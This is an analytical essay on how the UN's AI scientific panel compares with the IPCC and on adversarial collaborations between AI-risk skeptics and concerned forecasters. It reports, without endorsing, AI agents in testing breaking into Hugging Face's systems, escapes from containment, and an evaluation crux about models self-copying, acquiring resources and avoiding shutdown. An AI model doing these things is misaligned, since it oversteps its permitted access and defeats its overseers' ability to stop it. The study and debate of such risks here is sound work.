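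Approval also takes time. The IPCC completes a full set of assessments every five to seven years (IPCC, 2026). Special reports on single topics are quicker. More than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009 to scope one on extreme weather. Governments agreed to the report that April, and the IPCC released the summary 31 months later, in November 2011. AI time horizons that double every four to seven months would grow by a factor of roughly 20 to 200 in 31 months. The two reviews alone take 16 weeks, which is nearly one doubling at the faster rate.

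Governments can lose more time by arguing over deadlines. The IPCC's current cycle began in July 2023, and countries have struggled to agree on when to publish its three main reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the IPCC proposed 2028, when countries finish a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Some countries wanted longer, partly because back-to-back reports burden governments with few resources.

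Saudi Arabia and India asked to delay the IPCC's next report until 2029, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 March 2026* (2026) records that the meeting postponed the question to the following session. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called the meeting "frustrating and disappointing" in Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.

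The concern about workload is reasonable, but a delay to 2029 would mean that the 2028 negotiators finished before they received the evidence. A government could use the same tactic against an inconvenient report on AI.

### A faster panel at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country.

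The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The other 74 of the UN's 193 member states abstained or did not vote. If the Assembly had needed consensus, as the IPCC does, the United States could have held up the appointments. The panel first met on 3 March. Its members include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, who serve as individuals and do not commit the US government to anything.

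The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report came out on 1 July, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where the panel presents its work. It includes benchmark scores up to spring 2026, so its newest evidence was only a month or two old at publication.

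The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. If time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, any figure from July 2026 will by then be too low by a factor of about three to six.

One of the July predictions has held up so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that if progress continued at the same rate, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. That November, METR reported time horizons of about a working week. The panel deserves some credit, though "soon" would have fitted many other outcomes.

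The panel is less helpful on thresholds themselves. It notes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. Its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The Assembly also excluded military uses of AI, and the panel takes this to rule out malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military. It is therefore unclear how much the panel could say about biological weapons, which some of the developers' most important thresholds cover.

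Its rules differ from the IPCC's at nearly every step.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts serving as individuals |
| Choice of experts | Elected officers pick authors, largely from nominations by governments and observers | The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Scope | Governments agree on an outline for each report | The panel decides, within a non-military mandate |
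| Review | Experts first, then governments and experts, then governments again for the summary | The founding resolution sets no procedure |
| Final say | Governments | The panel |
| Disagreement | Authors describe rival views, and governments can put objections on record | A disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point |
| Uncertainty | Set terms for confidence and likelihood | Mostly ordinary words such as "may" |
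| Members' or authors' interests | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Members must declare interests, but the preliminary report does not include the declarations |
| Timing | Five to seven years for a full assessment | Every year, with short briefs in between |

Some of these differences were deliberate, and others arose because governments could not agree. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, and describes the negotiations in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules.

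That saved time in 2026, but it also means a reader of the July text can't look up how the panel reached its findings. The panel also describes risk in ordinary words, writing that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who thinks the chance is 1% and another who thinks it is 60% could both accept that sentence. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel would at least have had to say how confident it was.

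### Agreement that is "broad, but not unilateral"

The panel's members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". By "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous". The disclaimer applies equally to every finding, and no member's name appears beside an objection. If 12 members doubted the passage on loss of control and one doubted the passage on school literacy programmes, both passages would look equally secure.

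This is odd for a panel that describes its job as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. A short deadline may partly explain it. Forty people who had never worked together had three months to cover subjects from crop forecasts to cyberattacks, and a general disclaimer is much quicker to agree on than dozens of separate notes. But the panel held more than 60 online meetings, and a show of hands on the ten most important findings would have taken only a small part of one meeting.

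A panel can also reach agreement by leaving disputed points out of its text. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes this kind of criticism of the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that broadly "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition still referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio argues that successive official definitions have obscured the role of the people who build AI, and points out that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The panel's definition is accurate but incomplete, which would be a problem if a government copied it into a liability law.

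### The Umeå critique

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not established its independence. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

Tucker and colleagues first complain that nobody outside the panel knows its decision rules. The panel has not explained in its report what counts as consensus, what happens when members disagree, or how it chose and ranked its topics. They ask the panel to publish a method, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback. They also want competing views set out side by side, with calibrated terms for how strong the evidence is. The panel would not have to invent most of this, because the IPCC already does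 it.

They are also concerned about the panel's funding and its members' employers. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the disclosures are not public. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want public declarations from each member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must step aside.

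The third complaint is that the panel relies on what Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", even though it warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. They cite the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, but this is a weak example because METR, not a developer, runs those tests. A better example is the panel's statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, since outsiders can hardly check that figure.

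The panel could not avoid this kind of evidence altogether, because its job is to synthesize existing research, and much of the research on the newest models comes from the companies that built them. But it could mark each important claim as coming from a developer, from an outside tester with the developer's permission, or from someone who needed no permission. The IPCC's rule on unpublished material would be stricter. For instance, it would exclude the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment, because reviewers could not see it.

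Tucker and colleagues' remaining complaint is that the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. This is harder to judge, because the report also has long passages on children's rights, neglected languages and unequal access to computing power. But they are right that without a published method, readers cannot tell whether the panel ranked its topics by importance or by its members' specialties.

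The panel does not seem to have answered its critics point by point. They said it was unclear whether governments filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's FAQ, most of which appears to predate the critique, settles this by stating that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". It does not give a voting rule or define consensus.

There has been slightly more progress on conflicts of interest. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The acknowledgment is a start, but the critics had asked for a procedure to manage such conflicts.

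### The thematic briefs

In July the panel promised short briefs on urgent subjects and said likely topics included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. By late November it had published at least two briefs, neither on any of those topics.

The first brief came out on 21 September and dealt with AI agents that OpenAI was testing when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the intrusion to between May and July. The panel therefore took seven to 12 weeks from the end of the incident, compared with 31 months for the IPCC's report on extreme weather. It saved time by releasing an "advance unedited version". Oweke had warned in June that briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

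The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, lists three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal people did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. The International AI Safety Report had broken the risk down in almost the same way in February. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel discussed the incident separately from what more capable agents might do, and declined to predict a severe loss of control.

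This is the clearest case so far of an expert panel judging a disputed event while governments were still discussing it. The brief also adds weight to the alarm in Bengio's Security Council speech two days later, since the panel as a whole had already published similar concerns. It is again unknown how many of the 40 members endorsed each concern.

The brief also shows how much a verdict can depend on a definition. The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. In the International AI Safety Report, the term applies only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it falls well short of the report's February definition. It comes much closer to the panel's September definition, because stopping agents once does not prove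 that anyone can do so reliably. An official who compared the two texts might conclude that the experts had changed their minds, when some of the change was in the definition.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI goals. They question the panel's choice of this case, its framing and its proposed solution, and repeat their complaint that the panel's workings are opaque.

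The panel did acknowledge the company's part, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but it described agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree on which cause matters more, and so on whether the remedy should be better training methods or stricter liability for companies. A brief that set out both readings, with the number of members who favoured each, would have been more useful to a government choosing between those remedies.

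The second brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (a library entry from 20 November), covers how countries can build their own AI capacity. Its main finding is that countries have several routes to benefiting from AI and need not develop frontier models. This is useful to many governments, but there was no urgent dispute for it to settle.

### Two-thirds votes and recorded dissent

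Four months before the General Assembly created the panel, an Oxford research group's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise between the IPCC's procedure and full independence. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. A council of 40 member states would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council would also need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, and any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote.

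These rules would have suited the American objections of 2026 well. The United States could not have blocked a report alone, but it could have explained in a footnote what it disputed. It did not do this when it declined to back the International AI Safety Report. A footnote would have let other governments know whether it rejected a finding or just disliked the institution.

The danger is that a large group of states could override the experts, even though a single state can't. Under a two-thirds rule with 40 governments, 27 could rewrite a finding over the objections of every expert, and 14 could withhold approval. Morse and colleagues deliberately accept some political influence because they expect governments to take more notice of a report they helped to shape. That argument is fair for a chapter on sharing the benefits of AI, but it is much weaker for a question such as whether a model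 can break into a network, which governments can't settle by voting.

The experts would have followed different rules. The committee would have needed consensus on the annual report but only a two-thirds vote to approve reports from its four working groups. One of those groups could have proposed thresholds for AI capabilities and risks. Authors would have included all credible positions on an issue, though someone would still have had to decide which positions were credible. This rule might have sped up agreement more than the voting rules, because people have less reason to delay a report that includes their own argument.

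The General Assembly adopted neither the council of states nor the voting rules. The current panel writes its own procedures, so it could still adopt the best parts. It could vote on a short list of important findings and publish the results. For example, it could report that 29 members agree that a model has reached a stated capability, eight disagree because they think the testers gave the model too much help, and three abstain. Voting would add perhaps a few days. Members who work for AI companies might feel pressure from their employers if their votes were public, so the panel could publish the vote counts and reasons without names.

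A clearer record of the vote would not oblige anyone to act on it. Oweke argues that a panel loses credibility if governments interfere too much, and loses relevance if it is completely cut off from them. The UN panel's current design makes irrelevance the greater risk, because the panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, which has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

UNU is less worried about this, arguing that scientists are more credible when they assess evidence and leave the rules to others. The brief's lead author heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so its praise for the panel does not come from an outsider. But its argument has a good precedent in the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which has assessed evidence since 1955 without setting standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, among others, uses the committee's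 findings to shape safety rules. AI has no equivalent agency, so a finding by the UN panel that a model had crossed a threshold would have no obvious recipient.

### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

At least three people have served on both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir, and the German machine learning expert Bernhard Schölkopf. They are a small share of the panel's 40 members, but Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. The two projects are therefore less independent as checks on each other than governments may assume.

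The two texts also share evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the February 2026 safety report, including for the claim that confidence in AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Both texts take their figures on the growth of agents' abilities from METR, so an error in METR's timings would affect both.

The agreement of the other 37 or so members adds some evidence, because they were free to object and many of them work in fields that the safety report hardly covers. But when the panel repeats a claim and cites the safety report as its source, a government learns mainly that a second group found the first group believable.

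## Adversarial collaboration between skeptics and proponents

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on how to test or explore a dispute, do the work together and publish the result, whichever side it favours. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both bring together people who disagree, but neither requires them to test their disagreements.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration because unproductive academic debates frustrated him. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he saw scholars talk past each other, citing the evidence that suited them and ignoring the rest. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work out exactly where they disagree, settle what evidence would resolve the dispute, and then gather and publish that evidence together.

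Political psychologists have long argued over who is slowest to change their beliefs when the evidence changes. Some say people on the right, some say people at both extremes, and some see no difference between left and right. Opponents in this debate tested all three ideas in two studies of 6,181 people (Bowes, 2025, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*). They registered their plans beforehand so that nobody could choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

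Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy civilization by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute adapted adversarial collaboration. It had people who disagreed about the risk look for earlier events that would change their minds.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute had already tried persuasion on a larger scale in a 2022 tournament, but four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged seriously enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute gave a much smaller group more time and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results.

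The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected each to put that chance above 10%. The organizers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

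All 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when the tone became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

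Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four questions further for forecasts that took about an hour.

Afterward, the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried.

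The discussions probably explain little of the change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. A few participants said the discussions had influenced them, including a skeptic who afterwards took the arguments about AI systems seeking power more seriously. But the study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so it is unknown how much the medians would have moved anyway.

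The institute released the report on 11 March 2024 (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*), more than nine months after the discussions ended and more than 11 months after they began. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version that adds a second study. Its subtitle suggests that the researchers' hopes for the method remained modest.

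### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why thoughtful people might disagree by a factor of more than 100.

The simplest explanation is that the two groups had not understood each other. The study provides moderate evidence against this. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Most participants were also satisfied with their opponents, although three of the concerned group were not, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood. The evidence is limited because the concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics, and because being able to summarize an argument doesn't show that someone has given it much weight.

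Different expectations for the years up to 2030 seem to explain little of the groups' disagreement about the risk. The groups mostly still disagreed when they assumed that a particular event would happen, and no single question about the period to 2030 accounted for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. Six of the questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before companies released AI systems, made no difference to the median member of either group. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so short-term expectations may matter more than these results suggest.

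Probability theory also limits the chance a skeptic can give to a large increase in their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found the groups closer to agreement on a third possible source of disagreement, the more distant future. They asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below four on a ten-point scale.

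| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

Over a thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of serious harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks would hold AI back, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people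 might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

This makes the dispute less stark than the difference between forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy, since both were "too damn high". A government that has to make a decision may care more about such agreement on policy than about the gap between the forecasts.

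The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general, and Rosenberg and colleagues saw many signs of this. A concerned participant said the two groups start from different defaults. Skeptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% risk of extinction and the second gives 97%. More data on any one step won't settle which list to start from.

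The two groups also trusted different people. The most informative short-term question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. If the superforecasters' median rose to at least 5%, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

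*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, offers another reason for caution about comparing such figures. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, and uses a die to show why that matters. If you know that one side has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A skeptic may be reporting something like the lower figure and a concerned expert something like the higher one, in which case they could give very different answers despite knowing exactly the same things.

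### Value of information

The study's most reusable product is a pair of measures for ranking cruxes. One of them, value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. A good crux must have a reasonable chance of happening and must change the person's view if it does. An alien landing might transform someone's view of the future, but it is too unlikely to be a useful crux.

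Call the big question U (catastrophe by 2100) and the crux C. The measure compares the person's current forecast, p, with each forecast, q, that they would hold after learning the answer:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This distance, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as it moves. The value of information is the average of the two distances, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

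VOI = P(C) × D(forecast if C happens, p) + P(not C) × D(forecast if C does not happen, p)

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they often consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the estimated risk, more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. They then divided the result by the value of a perfect question, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This lets them compare skeptics with concerned participants, who have much more uncertainty to resolve.

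To illustrate the scale, they describe two forecasters, each with a crux about as informative as the best crux of that group's median member.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of a perfect question's value | About 5% | About 10% |

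In each column, the two possible forecasts, weighted by probability, average to the current one. For the concerned forecaster, 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25. They must average to the current forecast because anyone who expected their forecast to rise on average should already have raised it.

The two columns describe different questions. The concerned forecaster's crux is good news, such as a breakthrough in making AI safe, while the skeptic's is bad news. A question can therefore be very informative to both sides without bringing them closer together.

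### When a crux can narrow a gap

The second measure, value of discrimination, deals with this problem. It is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer.

Suppose the two forecasters in the table had been answering the same question. If the event happened, their forecasts would be 6.2% and 3.37%, or 2.8 points apart. If it did not, they would be 29.7% and 0.41%, or 29.3 points apart. Both give the event a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, which is the same as their current gap.

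The numbers were not chosen to produce this result. Neither person can expect their own forecast to change on average, so if they agree on how likely each answer is, they can't expect the average difference between their forecasts to change either. The expected gap cannot shrink, and it can grow if their forecasts might cross over. The same rule holds for the logarithmic measure, and on that scale these two forecasters should expect to end up further apart.

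The gap can shrink if they disagree about how likely the crux is. In this invented example, they also start 24 points apart:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that the crux happens | 50% | 2% | |
| Forecast if it happens | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Forecast if it does not | 10% | 0.4% | 9.6 points |

Either answer to the crux closes more than half of the gap between the two people, because most of the gap came from their different expectations about that answer. Neither person has to adopt the other's way of reasoning.

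Each also expects the other to be the one who changes their forecast. The concerned forecaster expects the skeptic to end up at about 15% on average, and the skeptic expects the concerned forecaster to end up at about 11%. Both can therefore enter the collaboration in good faith, sure that the evidence will persuade the other.

Opponents looking for a crux should therefore start with events that one side expects and the other doesn't. If they already agree on a question, learning the answer will not, on average, bring their views closer together.

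When two people disagree about how likely a crux is, averaging the gap requires choosing which probability to use. Rosenberg and colleagues compromise by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root. In the invented example, 50% and 2% combine to 12.5%. The choice barely matters there, since the gap is about ten points either way, but it matters a good deal for the real forecasts.

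### The best crux in the study

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether an evaluator would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI by the end of 2030. The evaluator, either ARC Evals (now METR) or "a project with similar objectives", would have to conclude that the best models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

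Some version of this question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the crux happens | 31.5% | 15% | |
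| Forecast if it happens | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22%. On the logarithmic scale, the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the gaps in the table gives a similarly small reduction of about one point, or 4.6%.

The result also depends on whose probability is used. The expected gap is still 22.7 points by Yael's figures, because Blake would hardly move and Yael cannot expect to move on average. It falls by 1.8 points by Blake's figures. The 5% is a compromise between Yael, who expects no convergence, and Blake, who expects a little.

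The group medians also help explain why the effect is so small. If an evaluator found these abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, leaving the groups 24 points apart. If no evaluator found them by the deadline, the concerned median would drop to about 23%. Most of the expected convergence comes from this second case.

The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed. Others thought that detecting dangerous abilities by 2030 would show that evaluators were doing their job well, and that governments might then act.

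For capability thresholds, this is still one of the study's more encouraging results. Nearly all the participants who disagreed about the fate of humanity accepted that an evaluator's finding would be relevant, and skeptics gave a demonstration much more weight than a theoretical argument. The two groups disagreed strongly about whether an evaluator would report such a finding, with median forecasts of 1% and 25%. A test can settle that kind of disagreement, even if it does little to resolve the one about 2100.

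### The cruxes after the events of 2026

Some incidents of 2026 resemble what the question describes, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the escapes from containment that Bengio described to the Security Council. By these accounts, however, none of them meets the question's conditions. People stopped the Hugging Face agents, and evading detection is easier than surviving an attempted shutdown. The question also requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, and neither Bengio nor the UN panel claimed that they do.

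The wording is ambiguous. An AI system might "avoid being shut down" by renting servers from several cloud companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one. Or it might have to break into well-protected data centres and run there undetected, which would be far harder for a large model that needs specialized hardware. The resolution rules leave the standard to the evaluator. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts is to work out what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group that the organizers choose, would decide which evaluators count. A skeptic might reasonably object to giving that role to the foundation that paid for the study and recommended many of the concerned participants.

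Some advances in AI would not matter to the participants. For one question in the study, they estimated the chance that an AI system would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median estimate was 10% among concerned participants and 20% among skeptics.

Both groups therefore thought such a mathematical solution unlikely, and their answers suggest it would hardly change their views about catastrophe. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's was 20% with a solution and about 24% without one, so a solution would, if anything, slightly reassure them.

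It is less certain that the participants would react as they predicted. In 2023 the concerned group generally did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention. Their answers could also change with more thought. One question asked how likely a catastrophe would be after two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour.

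The institute does not appear to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants. Asking them again would take little effort and would show whether the cruxes predicted changes in their forecasts. The most useful check would be to compare how much each person's forecast has changed since 2023 with how much they had said events like those of 2026 would change it. If skeptics who expected to stay at 0.1% are now at 2%, the measures of the cruxes need correcting before anyone uses them to choose which evaluations to fund.

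### How opponents in other sciences fared

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, most of them in psychology and economics. Asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% of the scholars said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

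Some of the complicated answers described real progress. One scholar said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. Another rejected the question, arguing that science is about evidence and that a scientist's prior beliefs are irrelevant. An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted a complete change because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

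Other answers sound more like self-justification. No scholar said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, but they cannot all be right. Isch and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose may avoid such projects, and that motivated reasoning can persist even in a carefully controlled study.

By comparison, 15 of the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants changed their forecasts, leaving out the typing error. The two figures measure different things, because a forecaster who goes from 0.05% to 0.07% hasn't changed sides. But recording forecasts before and after a collaboration catches changes that a scholar looking back might forget or deny, and Isch and colleagues recommend it for future research.

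Isch and colleagues also had a favourable sample. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the results leave out opponents who fell out in the first month. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, although nine of those would be selective about the circumstances.

Even so, the scholars' practical advice is useful for AI disputes. They recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, written predictions, and an agreement to publish whatever the result. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Several respondents valued junior researchers, who have less reputation invested in either theory. In a dispute over an AI model, the arbiter could also hold confidential test results that the developer would not give to a known critic.

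The method's greatest weakness for this purpose is that it is slow. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one part of a collaboration between supporters of three theories of consciousness. The theorists met in late 2020 to choose experiments, and the laboratories were still collecting data in December 2025. A disputed AI model would be obsolete long before five years had passed.

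Their project also shows how an agreed test can miss a theory's central claims. Each theory has to yield a prediction for every experiment, so the opponents may settle on a test that covers only peripheral claims. Robinson and colleagues address this by running several experiments, each testing the central claims of one theory, and by having every theorist state in advance how confident they are in each prediction. A wrong prediction then counts more heavily against a theory if its supporters were confident in it.

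Stating confidence levels for each prediction would work well in capability disputes. A skeptic about AI agents might be 95% sure that a model will fail at a month-long project with unclear instructions, but only 55% sure that it will fail at a month of well-specified programming. If the model completes the programming, the result counts only slightly against the skeptic. Without the confidence levels, a proponent could present the same result as a decisive defeat.

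An adversarial collaboration on a threshold could also be much faster than one on consciousness, because the two sides would not need to recruit and test hundreds of people. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Agreeing on the tasks would be the slow part, but the two sides could do that before the model exists.

### Public opponents find common ground

The participants in the 2023 study were anonymous, so they could change their forecasts without embarrassment. Doing so is harder for people whose names are attached to a position.

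Two widely read texts from April 2025 set out opposite expectations for AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI systems that take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published a list of points they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk.

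Most importantly, all five agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which roughly means AI that can match people across the board. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Much of their apparent clash of worldviews is therefore a disagreement about whether and when AI will reach that level of ability. In the 2023 study's terms, they had found the kind of crux that can narrow a disagreement, one to which the two sides assign very different probabilities.

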